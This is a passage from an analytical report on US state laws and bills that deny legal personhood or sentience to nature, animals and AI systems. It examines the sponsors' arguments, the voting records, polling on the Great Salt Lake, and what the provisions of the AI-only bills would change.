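| Washington, 2025 (bill only) | The same eleven categories as Utah | Courts, the legislature, public agencies | Granting or recognising legal personhood | Companies, and perhaps single rights |

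The differences would matter if someone sued in an AI system's name, for example to stop a company from deleting it. The case would probably fail today in all six states, since no American court has recognised an AI system as a person. In Ohio and Florida the special laws would not apply, and a judge would dismiss the case under the ordinary rules on standing. A Washington judge would do the same unless HB 2029 passes. In North Dakota the definition would defeat a claim under a statute about "persons", but a claim under judge-made law would face only the ordinary obstacles.

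In Idaho and Utah, the judge would have no choice. According to AI Frontiers, this is the main effect of the bans, because AI systems have no rights for the statutes to take away. If opinion about AI changed, judges in the other four states could respond to new arguments or evidence, but judges in Idaho and Utah could not while the bans stood.

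## Who backed these laws, and what did they say the danger was?

Two groups campaigned against legal status for nature. Businesses, mostly in farming, energy and construction, wanted to avoid lawsuits and new limits on their use of land and water. Religious and social conservatives thought that only human beings should have the rights of persons. Businesses led the opposition in Ohio and Washington, and conservatives led it in Utah and North Dakota. Both groups contributed to Idaho's law.

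### The businesses and the conservatives

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce opposed Toledo's Lake Erie amendment alongside the farm that sued the city. All for Ohio's *This is Not a Close Call*, a statement welcoming the federal ruling, calls the amendment an "extreme anti-business, out-of-state funded initiative". The complaint about out-of-state money is weak. CELDF, which helped the amendment's campaigners, is based in Pennsylvania, but the opponents far outspent the campaigners, and the chief opponent, BP, is based in London. In Washington State, home builders challenged the Spokane and Everett measures in court.

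Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. According to Liebman, the industry feared that personhood for animals would undermine its ability to do business. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which rates bills on whether they protect liberty and property, gave Nichols's bill a favourable score. Its analyst, Miller (2022), argued in *House Bill 720* that property rights include the right "to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". This is one of the few arguments for the bill that would apply directly to AI, as something people own.

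Utah's bill began with a constituent's suggestion. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a House committee that he "honestly just laughed" at first, then looked personhood up online and became concerned. Karen Andrews, a constituent of his, and Maryann Christensen, who runs a conservative group called Utah Legislative Watch, spoke for the bill at the Senate hearing. Andrews called it "a critical guardrail" for human uniqueness, and Christensen said that people should see themselves as stewards of nature, not its equals. Neither appealed to industry interests. In North Dakota, NDCAN campaigned on similar grounds, warning that human rights for computers, animals and nature would degrade "our unalienable rights given to us by God".

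The two groups needed different kinds of law. A company that fears lawsuits needs only a rule that stops them, which is roughly what Ohio and Florida passed. Someone who wants the law to affirm that humans are unique needs a declaration about who can be a person, and AI is an obvious thing to include in one. Idaho is a partial exception, because farmers raised the issue there and still got a declaration. This difference may help explain why AI appears in the laws of Idaho and Utah but not in those of Ohio and Florida, though a handful of states can only suggest a pattern.

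### Four arguments

The most concrete complaint was the Ohio Chamber's objection that companies could be sued over practices that fully complied with state and federal environmental law. This was accurate, because a permit was no defence under Toledo's amendment.

In Idaho the threat to business was more remote. Nichols told senators that there was "a great push" to give farm animals human rights or personhood. Miller quoted a 2016 essay by two law professors at Rutgers, who wrote that "a morally just world would have no pets, no aquaria, no zoos" and no herds of sheep or cows. So some advocates do want to end livestock farming, but the lawsuits Miller cited concerned chimpanzees, elephants and hippos descended from those of the Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar. A federal magistrate judge treated the hippos as "interested persons" in 2021, but only so that their lawyers could question American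 experts for a case in Colombia.

Supporters of the bills also said that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. Brooks told the House committee that "attorneys and environmentalists" were "arming themselves" with it. His examples included Happy, the elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and the Komi Memem River in Brazil, according to *What is a person?*, a KSL news report on the hearing. Nichols said groups were trying "to keep natural resources from being utilized".

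This description is hostile, but campaigners did say as much openly. In The Salt Lake Tribune (2022), Denise Cartwright, the founder of Save Our Great Salt Lake, said the lake should have "a right to flourish" and be treated as a sovereign entity, though she called this a longer-term goal. Another member, Nan Seymour, told the House committee that Brooks's bill would obstruct a "globally proven path to restoration", but the record abroad is more mixed than that. Still, Utah's legislators were responding to a real campaign about a lake in their own state, while Idaho had no such campaign. When a colleague asked Nichols whether personhood was causing problems in Idaho, she said her bill was "proactive".

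The conservatives mainly argued that rights for nonhumans would devalue human rights. "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligence," Nichols said, according to Deseret News, adding that children's rights should not be equal to those of trees or bodies of water. Andrews said that if lawmakers extended the word "person" to lakes, puddles and rodents, "you're going to change what humanity is." Humanize's *Utah Outlaws Nature Rights* (2024), a commentary welcoming the Utah law, compares rights for nature to inflation, which makes each unit of a currency worth less.

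The comparison with inflation seems wrong for most rights. A child's right not to be assaulted is no weaker because an elephant has a right to leave a zoo. Rights do compete over the same resource, since a farmer cannot use water guaranteed to a lake. But the farmer would lose just as much if the legislature reserved the same water by ordinary regulation, so the loss comes from the policy, not the lake's legal status.

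Opponents repeatedly asked why companies could be persons if rivers could not. Senator Michelle Stennett, an Idaho Democrat, called this inconsistent, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect companies. In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy answered that corporations had not been granted personhood, which is incorrect. Humanize gives a better reply, that companies are associations of human beings and the law gives them rights because this makes it easier to do business. That explains the difference, but it also implies that usefulness can justify creating a legal person. Whether a river should be one would then depend on whether personhood is useful, and New Zealand's parliament thought it was.

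Brooks compared the issue to disputes over gender. He told the House committee that the legislature needed to define a person as it had already defined a boy and a girl, or it would have "the same arguments we had in the past". On the House floor he said that ten years earlier nobody questioned what a woman was. The comparison linked an unfamiliar subject to one on which most of his colleagues already had firm views. It also treated "person" as a biological term, and Brooks told senators that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". But the bill's definition also covers the rights of persons other than individuals, such as companies.

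Finally, legislators said that personhood for nonhumans would have absurd results. Lee Heider, the bill's floor sponsor in the Idaho Senate, said that without the bill people could be arrested for chopping down a tree, and that anyone who kicked a cat across the street could be arrested for kicking a human. Idaho already has a law against cruelty to animals. His colleague James Patrick said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." In Utah, Kennedy asked how anyone would "give a cow a driver's license or the right to vote". Lawyers for animals and rivers have not asked for anything like this, and companies are legal persons even though they can't vote or drive.

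### The tree, the orangutan and the robot brothel

Nichols gave Idaho's House committee three examples of personhood going wrong elsewhere. Liebman checked all of them and found that none was accurate.

The first was a tree in another state that, according to Nichols, had been given personhood and now owned a house and everything around it. She meant a well-known oak in Athens, Georgia. According to local legend, Colonel W.H. Jackson deeded the tree to itself in 1832, along with the land within eight feet of it, because he was so fond of it. The deed may never have existed, and no court has ruled on the tree's status. The original oak blew down in 1942, and a garden club planted a sapling grown from one of its acorns in its place. The city tolerates the story and looks after the tree.

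Her second example was an orangutan that had gained personhood in another country and come to Florida under an agreement that its status would follow it. This was Sandra, who was born in a German zoo in 1986 and moved to one in Argentina in 1994. Argentine judges described animals as holders of rights, and one court declared Sandra a nonhuman person, but a higher court overturned that declaration. Sandra later moved to an ape sanctuary in Florida. Liebman found no agreement about her status, and one country's ruling would not bind another's courts anyway. Of the three examples, this one is the closest to the truth, because a court had recognised an ape as a person for a time.

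The third was a robot brothel in Texas whose owners, Nichols said, "were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". In 2018 a Canadian company, KinkySdollS, planned to open a business in Houston where customers would pay to have sex with robotic dolls. The city council unanimously banned such businesses, and the company dropped the plan. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots. The company had good reason not to, because it would have owed them wages and needed their consent.

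Idaho was the first state to ban personhood for AI. The ban's sponsor gave three examples, and only the brothel involved machines. Her one concrete case of AI gaining rights had not happened.

### How the parties voted

Liebman reports that Republicans in the two states voted 162 to 5 for the nonpersonhood bills and that Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. Those figures add up to 165 votes in favour, but the four roll calls show only 157. The recount below uses the names listed in the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) and in FastDemocracy's *H.B. 249 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), a bill-tracking page.

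| Chamber | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho House | 50 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Idaho Senate | 28 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Utah House | 57 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Utah Senate | 19 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 154 | 5 | 3 | 34 |

The eleven members of Utah's House who voted no were almost certainly all Democrats. FastDemocracy does not name them, but Liebman counts five Republican votes against the bills, and all five were cast in the Idaho House. The Utah Senate split along party lines, according to *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* (Williams, 2024).

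Liebman's Republican total is therefore eight too high, but his conclusion still holds. About 97 percent of the Republicans who voted supported the bans, and about 92 percent of the Democrats opposed them. Senator Grant Burgoyne of Idaho, one of the three Democrats in favour, called personhood for animals "absurd and ridiculous" and said the idea struck him as "a little too 'woke'".

Liebman attributes the split to a conservative philosophy that resists extending moral and legal status. Surveys partly support this, since conservatives are less likely than liberals to favour animal rights. But the division also depends on what a bill does. After North Dakota's senators replaced the ban in their bill with a definition, all of them voted for it, including the Democrats.

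### Public opinion in Utah

Six residents spoke against Brooks's bill at the House committee hearing. One of them, Sadie Braddock, a master's student at Utah State University, cited a university survey she had worked on, which found that 60 percent of Utahns somewhat or strongly supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. The committee approved the bill 13 to 1, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2024).

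For the *Utah People & Environment Poll*, Schad, Braddock and colleagues (2024) picked 3,750 residents at random from a postal service list and contacted them up to four times between March and May 2023, offering a questionnaire online or on paper. They got 442 usable replies, a response rate of 12 percent, and weighted the answers by household size, age, education and gender.

The 60 percent figure seems to come from a question about ten ways to protect the lake. One was to change water law "to grant the GSL its own rights to water", so that a consistent amount would reach it. Of the 433 people who answered, 27 percent somewhat supported this, 33 percent strongly supported it, and 17 percent opposed it. More people, about 73 percent, supported paying farmers to switch from crops that need a lot of water, such as alfalfa.

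These results are weaker evidence for rights of nature than Braddock suggested. The question did not mention legal personhood, and someone could support it just because they want more water in the lake. With so few replies, the sampling error alone is about five points either way. People who care about the environment were probably more likely to fill in a sixteen-page booklet about it. In the survey, 77 percent put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth, and the researchers did not weight the answers by party.

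Utah State University repeated the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, after the ban passed. Its *2025 Utah People & Environment Poll (UPEP) Executive Report* (2025) lists giving the lake its own rights among the most popular options, but does not give a percentage for that question. About 468 people replied. The researchers deliberately sampled more rural and minority residents, and 19 percent of respondents were Black, in a state with very few Black residents.

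Even with these problems, the surveys make it unlikely that most Utahns objected to the lake having some rights. At least on the narrow reading, the statute would let the legislature guarantee the lake a share of water without making it a person, so a majority could want that share for the lake and still agree with the statute in rejecting personhood. Voters in Toledo, Everett and Orange County went further and approved broad rights for nature, but each of those votes covered a single city or county.

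### Was it a moral panic?

Liebman interprets the campaigns in Idaho and Utah as a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used this term for episodes in which a group or condition comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests", often because people grossly exaggerate the danger. Liebman's evidence is mainly Nichols's examples and the repeated claim that campaigners wanted nonhumans to have the same rights as people. Brooks said that the lawyers for the elephant in New York wanted "to call it a 'human being'", but they had asked a court to let her move to a sanctuary.

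Conservative media also made mistakes. The Daily Wire's *Utah Lawmakers Advance Bill To Prevent The Granting Of Personhood To Nature* traces the movement to a United Nations biodiversity body set up in 2012, but Tamaqua passed its ordinance six years before that, and Ecuador adopted its constitution four years before.

Some of Liebman's evidence is weaker. He points out that the Idaho bill declared an emergency, but it took effect on 1 July, the usual date for new laws in Idaho. He also devotes a long paragraph to Nichols's extreme views and her links to the far right, which may help explain her motives but have little bearing on whether the law was a good idea. Liebman chairs a law school's Justice for Animals program, so he is not a neutral observer.

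The description fits Idaho best, because no one there was campaigning for personhood and the sponsor's examples were wrong. It fits Utah less well, because Brooks exaggerated but the campaign for the lake and the elephant case were both real. It hardly fits Ohio, where Toledo had passed a law that exposed farms to fines and lawsuits.

There was also a serious case for the laws, which their supporters mostly failed to make. A right to flourish is too vague for a farmer or factory owner to know what it requires, and a federal judge had struck down Toledo's amendment largely for that reason. If any resident may sue, a business that follows every rule can still spend a year in court, even if it wins. A river also cannot choose its lawyer, give instructions or object to a settlement, so whoever speaks for it gains power over its neighbours without having to win an election or answer to a client.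 Utah Representative Norm Thurston came closest to this argument when he said that giving animals the rights of a person creates "a whole morass of problems", including guardianship.

These are good objections to Toledo's amendment, but they do not by themselves justify a ban on personhood. Legislators can define duties precisely, limit who may sue and decide who appoints a guardian. New Zealand split the choice of the Whanganui's two guardians between the iwi and a minister. Spain avoided new penalties, although it let anyone sue. A legislature that dislikes all such arrangements can decline to create them.

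The bans therefore matter mainly as a restraint on judges and local councils. Some restraint on judges is defensible. Two of the seven judges on New York's highest court voted for Happy, so a court could plausibly have ruled for an animal, and a statute settles the question before anyone has to pay for a lawsuit. A state could have got the same certainty by telling its courts to leave new kinds of legal person to the legislature. Idaho and Utah went further and denied legal personhood to rivers, animals and AI.

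Utah legislators did not examine that choice closely. According to the Utah State Senate (2024), the bill passed its Senate committee by two votes to one, with the other three members absent. The full Senate then passed it without debate.

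## How do the AI-only bills of 2025 and 2026 differ?

In 2025, legislators began writing AI-only bills, which are nonpersonhood bills that name AI systems and leave out nature and animals. The most ambitious ones, in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, also contain a non-sentience clause, which declares that AI systems are not conscious or sentient for the purposes of state law. None of those bills had passed by early December 2026, and no state has enacted a non-sentience clause. Tennessee enacted an AI-only law in April 2026, but it only changes a definition.

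In *Denying Personhood to AI* (May 2026), Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander surveyed the bills and found that many share almost identical wording. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Alexander and Caviola count twelve states with such bills since 2022, including Idaho and others whose bills also cover nature.

### Which of the bills became law?

Missouri's bill came first, when Representative Amato proposed the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" in 2025. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*, it would have excluded AI systems from the legal definition of a person and declared them non-sentient. An AI system could not have married, owned property, or served as a company's officer, director or manager, and humans or companies would have been responsible for any harm it caused. The bill failed, and Representative Miller reintroduced it in 2026 as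 the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, with almost no changes. A House committee then revised some of the duties. The new version had not become law by September, and Missouri's regular session ends in May, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced Ohio's version, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, in 2025. Its main provisions match Missouri's. A House committee held three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio Legislature, but did not send the bill to the floor. The bill lapses when the two-year session ends this month. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation by their December deadline.

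In Wisconsin, Assembly Bill 959 would have declared that AI systems are not conscious, sentient or self-aware, and barred them from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities. Legislators considered it in early 2026 but did not pass it.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 covers more than AI, although its sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, promoted it as an AI-only bill. According to BillTrack50's *HB3546*, it would deny personhood to AI systems, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. These are Idaho's four categories with AI moved to the front, and the bill has a similar saving clause for companies. The House passed it 94–2 on 23 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in April, according to PRIA's *HB 3546*. The full Senate never voted on it, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead on 14 May.

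Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 was originally much broader than the law it became. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original text also defined "life", "natural person" and "human being", the last from fertilisation onwards, which would have drawn the bill into the dispute over abortion. On 6 April 2026 the state's senators replaced the whole text with a rule that "person", as used in the state's code, does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or machines of any type. Some legislators in Idaho are also working on both AI and embryo personhood. The state's law denies personhood to AI, and a proposed bill would grant full personhood to embryos from conception, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

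The Senate passed this version 26–6 that day and the House followed 93–2 on 8 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The law firm Orrick reports that the law took effect on 23 April. Both sources still describe it as excluding AI from the definitions of "life" and "human being", but the amendment had removed those definitions.

Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, Kentucky, announced a bill in September 2026 that would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). The next regular session opens in January 2027, so nobody has voted on the bill yet.

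| Measure | Entities listed | Non-sentience clause | Marriage, property and company office | Liability rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri HB 1462 and HB 1746 | AI | Yes | Bans all three | Yes, detailed | Neither became law |
| Ohio HB 469 | AI | Yes | Bans all three | Yes | In a House committee, about to lapse |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | AI | Yes | Bans all three | AI cannot be responsible | Did not become law |
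| Oklahoma HB 3546 | AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | No | Not mentioned | No | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Tennessee SB 837 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware, machines | No | Not mentioned | No | In force |
| Kentucky proposal | AI | Not announced | Not announced | AI is no shield from criminal liability | Announced only |

### What would each provision change?

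No American court has recognised an AI system as a person, so much of this legislation would restate existing law. Some provisions would go further, but those did not attract attention.

The denial of personhood would mainly restrain judges, as it does in Idaho and Utah. Tennessee's law is weaker. Like North Dakota's, it only sets a default definition for the state's code, although AI Frontiers counts it as a ban.

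Ohio's bill would define AI, which Idaho and Utah did not do. The definition covers any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". It would include a chess program as well as any future simulation of a complete human brain. Ohio's 2019 clause on nature exempts human creations, so the two laws would not overlap.

The marriage ban would have no immediate effect because, as AI Frontiers points out, no jurisdiction allows people to marry AI systems. It could matter if another state or country began to allow such marriages and someone married to an AI system moved to Ohio. Claggett's stated concern is that a spouse often makes medical and financial decisions for a partner. AI Frontiers sees some merit in this and suggests a law that bans only these marriages and the recognition of those performed elsewhere.

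The property clause is more significant because it also covers ownership of what an AI system produces. Under Missouri's bill, assets associated with an AI system would belong to the person or organisation responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". These are often different parties. If a designer uses a company's model to create a logo, the company developed the system and the designer operated it, and the clause does not specify whose claim comes first. At present, their contract would normally determine who owns the logo.

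The clause would also make it harder for a later court to give some victims a remedy. Suppose an AI agent controls a cryptocurrency account, its developer is anonymous, and it defrauds someone. Under present law the victim cannot sue the agent, since nobody can sue a piece of software. Under the bill, an Ohio court could not fill that gap by ordering the agent to pay, because any attempt to hold it liable would be void.

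The ban on company office would close a route to the benefits of personhood that the enacted laws leave open, in which an AI system runs a company. Most states already require the directors of a corporation to be human. Limited liability companies have looser rules, and their founders can agree to follow a program's decisions without giving it a title. Missouri's wording extends to any "similar role", which might or might not cover that arrangement. A human director who approved whatever an AI system recommended would comply with the ban.

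The liability rules would change the most. Missouri's bill states that an AI system cannot be at fault, which is already the law. It then makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether they used the system as intended or misused it. Read literally, this makes customers strictly liable. If a small shop's AI agent published a false claim about a competitor, the shop would be responsible even if it had been careful, while the developer would pay only if the competitor proved negligence or a defect. Ohio's bill would also make users liable, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). So a bill meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming AI could shift some of the cost from developers to users.

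Other parts of Missouri's bill are stricter on companies. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse its owner or developer. Courts could make a parent company pay if it had deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to cover damages. Owners and developers would have to report deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. In 2026 the Missouri House committee moved some of these duties from owners to "deployers", those who put a system into use, and made developers alone responsible for demonstrating safety features. It also gave companies that had already adopted a compliance policy until March 2027. These changes look like ordinary negotiation over a regulation and have little to do with whether AI is a person.

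Kentucky's proposal aims to stop people from escaping responsibility for a crime by using AI to carry it out, according to Buczek (2026) in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Someone who deliberately uses AI to commit fraud is already guilty of fraud. The hard case is an AI agent that commits a crime its user did not intend, because most serious crimes require intent. Denying that AI is a person would not change what the user intended, so a legislature that wanted to punish careless users would have to make carelessness an offence.

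### What reasons did the sponsors give?

Sponsors have given three main reasons: that human beings have a special status, that companies might blame their machines, and that chatbots harm children.

The religious argument is the clearest link to the earlier laws. Claggett told reporters that humans are made in the image of God ("imago dei") and that a synthetic intelligence never could be, however well developed. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Maynard said that rights are "endowed by our Creator" and that machines must never have the status of the people they serve. Tennessee's Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted to separate AI from "God-created life". Supporters of the Utah and North Dakota bills made similar arguments about rivers and animals.

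The argument about blame is new. Claggett wants courts to clearly blame the human wrongdoer and "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Maynard told reporters that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents "onto the AI", which he compared to a hammer, according to SAN. Air Canada tried something like this in 2024, when it argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost under ordinary law, without any statute on AI personhood.

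Concern for children is part of the case for the bills in Oklahoma and Tennessee. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots, attempts to run AI systems for office in Wyoming and abroad, and an "AI-powered" robot that a major company appointed chief executive. The House sponsor, Michele Reneau, presented the bill as a response to all of these. It is hard to see how the bill would help prevent such deaths, since a chatbot behaves the same way whether or not the law calls it a person, and a teenager who talks to one probably has no view on the question.

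Legislators have more direct ways to protect children. Maynard had a separate bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and Tennessee's legislature passed a chatbot safety bill in the same session as the personhood law. Under Missouri's liability rules, grieving parents would probably still have to prove negligence or a design defect, because the "user" who directed the chatbot was their own child.

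The reasons given for the earlier laws were different. Representative Hunter Abell, who introduced Washington's copy of Utah's law, called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda", according to The Regulatory Review. North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, also blamed groups such as the World Economic Forum, which he accused of wanting to phase out Congress and the state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

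The AI-only bills reverse the earlier argument about business. Legislators in Idaho and Ohio acted to protect farms and companies from lawsuits brought for animals or a lake. Claggett, Maynard and Camuel say they want to make sure people harmed by AI can still hold someone responsible. A Democrat who opposed Idaho's bill could consistently support that goal.

### Did the parties vote differently?

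Democrats in Idaho and Utah voted 34 to 3 against the nonpersonhood bills, but the newer bills have drawn much more Democratic support. Republicans hold 75 of the 99 seats in Tennessee's House, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted for the personhood bill when it passed 93–2. In Oklahoma, Republicans hold about 80 of the 101 House seats, so at least a dozen Democrats supported Maynard's bill, including Amanda Clinton, a co-author. Kentucky's proposal comes from a Democrat.

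Tennessee's Senate may be an exception. Six senators voted no, and the chamber has six Democrats. If the no votes were theirs, Democratic senators and representatives voted differently on identical text two days apart, so party alone did not determine their votes.

Tennessee's result is easy to explain, because its law is a definition, and every North Dakota senator had voted for a definition in 2023. Oklahoma's result is more surprising, because its bill is an actual ban and covers rivers and animals in much the same words as Idaho's, which all twelve Democrats in Idaho's House opposed. The most likely explanation is that the sponsor and the short title presented Oklahoma's bill as a measure about AI. Oklahoma's Democrats may also differ from Idaho's, and the public gained four years of experience with chatbots between the two votes. Still, this is the closest the bills come to a controlled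 comparison, and it suggests that the subject and the stated reasons mattered more than the text.

Oklahoma's bill won 98 percent of the votes cast in the House but died without a vote in the Senate, while Idaho and Utah enacted theirs over solid Democratic opposition. Because these bills address a danger that has not arrived, legislators can easily vote for them and can also easily postpone them. The Missouri and Ohio bills faced a further difficulty because they would impose duties on businesses. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to separate state regulation of AI.

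### Why is denying consciousness different from denying personhood?

A state legislature can decide whether AI systems are legal persons in that state, because legal persons exist only where the law recognises them, but it has no such power over whether AI systems are conscious. If Ohio declares them non-sentient, that doesn't change whether they can suffer. The declaration only directs officials to proceed as if AI systems weren't sentient.

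Personhood and sentience are also questions that can have different answers. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers the objection that AI must be conscious before it can be a legal person by pointing out that companies are legal persons without being conscious. A legislature could therefore let AI systems own assets and pay damages while declaring them non-sentient, or refuse them personhood while admitting that it does not know whether they feel anything.

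Public debate often conflates AI consciousness with legal personhood. The Regulatory Review describes at least nine states as having bills or laws that deny AI "consciousness, legal personhood, or moral status", and calls Oklahoma's an AI consciousness bill. Most of these measures, including the laws of Idaho and Utah, deny only personhood. The Missouri and Ohio bills each deny both consciousness and personhood in a single provision.

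#### The case for and against denying personhood

The best argument for denying AI personhood is that personhood could shield developers from liability, a risk that Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, also raised with SAN. Sital Kalantry of Seattle University gave the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, someone it injured might not be able to hold the manufacturer liable.

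Conservatives also argue that judges could recognize AI personhood without any vote. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report from the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) argues that American law develops by analogy and that a case for AI personhood could start from the rights companies already have. He thinks existing social and legal trends point towards some kind of recognition. A statute would prevent courts from granting personhood on their own.

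Many opponents of the bans agree that AI should not be a legal person now. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. It warns against treating a system as a moral agent because it behaves sociably, and against comparing AI with enslaved people, which could trivialise the achievement of human rights. But legal systems can refrain without a ban, since current law does not treat AI as a person.

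The case against a ban rests on its later drawbacks. AI Frontiers argues that the dangers of personhood depend on which rights a system holds, since an AI system that can be sued differs from one that can vote. Legislators could ban AI voting, or AI access to bank accounts, and leave the question of other rights open. Kalantry also thinks it "very premature" to decide either way. Froomkin considers the bills well meant but would rather have legislators settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules differ and injured people currently have to litigate the question.

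The ban on personhood seems defensible but not very useful. It protects against a ruling that no American court has come close to making, and a later legislature can repeal it. A definition like Tennessee's achieves much of the same purpose with fewer drawbacks.

#### The case for and against non-sentience clauses

Supporters could defend a non-sentience clause as a legal convention. Statutes define death and intoxication so that courts need not debate them in each case, and a non-sentience clause would likewise spare judges from weighing rival expert testimony on machine consciousness. It would also stop a company from resisting regulation by claiming that its product has interests, a risk that The Regulatory Review acknowledges even though it opposes the clauses. Finally, the clause is probably correct for now, since The Regulatory Review says that no current system is a strong candidate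 for consciousness under any leading theory.

The comparison with death and intoxication is weak, because those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement. The Regulatory Review reports a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have "inner experience" within ten years. AI researchers are not experts on consciousness, so the figure is better evidence of the extent of the disagreement than of the answer. But the clauses cover every future system as well as today's, and contain no procedure for revising them if the evidence changes. Smith, Caviola and Alexander found that experts on consciousness had little input into these bills.

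Claggett defends his clause as a statement of fact rather than a convention. According to News From The States, he said that his bill tries to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient" and that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. The example undermines his case, because a donkey is sentient whether or not it can talk, and Ohio punishes cruelty to animals. The belief that only humans bear God's image can support a rule that machines are never equal to people, but it doesn't imply that nothing else can feel. Most people who hold the belief think that animals feel pain.

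Another objection is that the bills could discourage research on AI consciousness. An article in The Regulatory Review cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a federal health agency from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96 percent, and the shortage lasted 24 years. Officials might similarly treat AI consciousness as a closed subject. This seems the weakest of the objections, because the amendment targeted an agency that funded the research, while the AI bills, as the article concedes, do not touch research funding.

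The decisive objection to the clause is that the rest of the bill doesn't need it. Missouri's rules on marriage, property, company office and liability would work the same way if AI systems were conscious. For example, the bill would void a company's attempt to shift blame to a machine whether or not the machine was conscious. The clause would instead affect laws that nobody has yet passed, such as an AI welfare rule modelled on animal cruelty statutes. A later legislature could override the clause by enacting such a rule, but opponents could point to a statute that had already declared there was nothing to protect.

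## Which allies and opponents carry over to disputes about AI?

Religious conservatives oppose legal status for AI much as they opposed it for rivers, but the positions of most other groups have changed. Campaigners against corporate power helped write the first American river laws, while critics with similar concerns now argue against rights for machines. Farms and home builders generally fought river rights, whereas AI companies disagree with one another about legal status for AI. The opponents now also include people who fear losing control of advanced AI.

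| Group | Position on legal status for AI | Closest counterpart in the river disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and family-policy conservatives | Against | The same movement, also against |
| Left critics of technology companies | Against | Opponents of corporate personhood, who supported river rights |
| AI-risk advocates | Mostly against | None |
| AI welfare researchers | Undecided, but want the question taken seriously | Animal advocates |
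| Scholars who want AI systems to own property and make contracts | For limited rights | None, though New Zealand's settlements were also bargains |
| AI companies | Divided | Farms and builders, mostly against |

### Conservatives lose an ally

John Ehrett, a lawyer who was chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, wrote a detailed conservative case against AI personhood for the Institute for Family Studies in April 2026. Ehrett expects four kinds of harm. Developers could avoid paying for damage their systems cause, and they would gain political power. Legal personhood would make relationships with chatbots more respectable, which could leave people lonelier. People would also come to see personhood as a matter of intelligence, which would hurt those with intellectual disabilities and might encourage abortion and euthanasia.

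The argument about intelligence fits the animal cases better than the river disputes, where it had little place because nobody claims that a river is intelligent. Lawyers for two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, told New York courts that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, pursue goals and punish those who break the group's rules. Ehrett points out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, appear to have many similar abilities. He would deny personhood to both because neither can bear legal duties. Babies can't bear them either, but he answers, following the law professor Richard Cupp, that a baby belongs to a community whose members normally can. This protects every human regardless of ability. It also means that no evidence about a machine could make it a person, although legislators could still protect it from cruelty.

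Ehrett supports the aim of Ohio's HB 469 but thinks its wording undermines that aim. He argues that by calling AI systems "nonsentient entities" and denying that they can marry, the drafters imply that there is something to deny, whereas nobody has felt a need to legislate that "hammers and hatchets are not persons". He would rather treat AI as a product under ordinary product liability law. He also suggests Congress clarify that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover generative AI.

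Conservatives and businesses wanted compatible things in the river disputes, but Ehrett expects AI to divide them. He calls rights for chimpanzees a marginal cause and thinks rights for AI would have considerably more money behind them. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, another report from the same institute, Hayden (2026) defends state AI laws against the sweeping federal override that technology lobbyists want. He examined 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 imposed rules specifically on companies that develop or deploy AI. A family-policy group is defending regulation of business, which few opponents of river rights did.

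### Why do the same states recognise embryos?

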